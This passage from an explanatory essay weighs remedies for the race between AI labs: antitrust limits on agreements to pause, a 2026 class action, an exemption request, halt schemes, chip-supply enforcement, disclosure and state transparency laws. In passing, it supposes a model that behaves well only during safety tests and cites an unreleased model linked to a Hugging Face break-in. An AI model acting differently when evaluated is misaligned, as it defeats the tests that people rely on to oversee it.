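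| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides independently to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause if a model fails safety tests | High, because it resembles an ordinary restriction of output |
| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
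| A law requires the labs to pause | None |

This settles part of the argument between Sacks and Doctorow. Sacks was right that a lab can slow down without permission, and Doctorow had good reason to think a pact between labs would be illegal.

Felstead notes that American courts do not treat tacit coordination, like that between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as a conspiracy in itself. Two labs might therefore slow down lawfully by watching each other, without signing a contract. But if they discussed the slowdown to reassure each other, they would risk creating an agreement.

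In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the developers, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that development should slow for safety, but they don't want private companies to control how. The lawsuit doesn't establish that there was an agreement, though the threat of more lawsuits could discourage labs from talking to each other.

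*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

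Kanter's argument works well for sharing information about safety. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could cover information about dangerous faults in AI models, but it would not clearly cover agreements about when to release a model or how fast to improve one. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers and competitors could still sue.

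An exemption for agreements about pace would fill that gap, but it would also give the labs the control over output that a cartel wants. A law that limits the pace seems better if legislators will pass one. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, and public officials rather than the labs set the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration rejected Amodei's idea, and Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so such a federal law looks unlikely for now.

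### A halt and who would enforce it

If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, splitting up the labs or slowing them slightly would not be enough. Proponents of the technology account therefore call for a halt, technical progress on alignment, or a halt until alignment has progressed enough.

A halt takes more organisation than any other remedy. Someone has to define what must stop, detect secret training runs and punish offenders in every country that could build the system. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The signatories evidently think governments still lack some of the tools they need.

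Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, that would depend heavily on testing. If tests revealed that a model had dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and then other developers would do the same. Researchers would investigate, and work would resume only once it met certain safety thresholds. This might work for a danger that tests can reveal, but Anthropic has struggled to interpret its own tests of biological risk. The scheme would also be of little use against a model that behaves well only during testing.

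A concentrated supply chain would make it easier for a government to enforce a halt, because inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. Felstead, who treats this concentration as a problem for competition, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has an even firmer hold on the machines that print them. Inspectors would have a harder time with chips that companies already own, and with better algorithms that need fewer chips.

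A halt that applied only to the most capable models could also make the race more dangerous afterwards. The leaders would have to wait while the others caught up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close runner-up can push the leader to take more risks.

Schneier and Sanders reject pauses for the same reason they reject government screening, and add that China's success with open-weight models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment would be futile. The point about China is a good objection to a pause in one country but a weaker one to a halt that China joined. Getting China to join would require solving much of the problem the rivalry account describes. A halt, the strictest remedy for a technological danger, therefore needs stronger institutions than any of the milder remedies.

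Technical progress on safety does not require global enforcement, and researchers can work on it immediately. But it may not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger grows steadily as capabilities outrun safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities. This is because some firms would accept the remaining risk in exchange for faster growth.

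### Measures that help on several accounts

People who disagree about the cause could still support making labs disclose what their unreleased models can do. Disclosure would make it harder for a lab to secretly evade a slowdown. It would also help if the technology is the main danger, because unreleased models can cause harm, as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in did. Insurers could use the information to set premiums, and critics of the companies would no longer have to rely on what executives chose to publish.

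Labs will object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. It could also intensify the race, as Armstrong and colleagues feared, if a lab learns that its rival is close behind. According to Mondaq, discussions between competitors about capabilities and release dates also raise antitrust questions. Labs could partly address these problems by reporting to a public agency, which would tell the others only whether each lab was keeping to an agreed limit. This would require the labs to trust the agency and the public to trust that the labs had not captured it.

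Another option is common rules for all developers, which reduce the disadvantage of being careful and can apply to public laboratories as well as private ones. Most American rules so far are about transparency. Tam's *United States* explains that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal safeguards remain mostly voluntary, although members of both parties in Congress have proposed mandatory audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

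The proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws, but Sacks's complaint that regulation protects large companies applies to them too. Other critics doubt that American rules can do much about developers abroad. The objection from the technology account is harder to answer. If a rule lets companies proceed after passing certain tests, and those tests miss the danger, every developer could comply and still build something it can't control.

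Schneier and Sanders's proposal to tax AI companies' profits and redistribute the money would help a doctor whose managers had replaced her with a machine, while disclosure and common safety rules would not. It might also make the commercial race less intense, because companies would lose less by coming second if the winner's profits were heavily taxed. AI companies could reply that the tax would leave them less money for safety research or drive them abroad. The tax would also do little to deter a government that wanted to win the race for military reasons.
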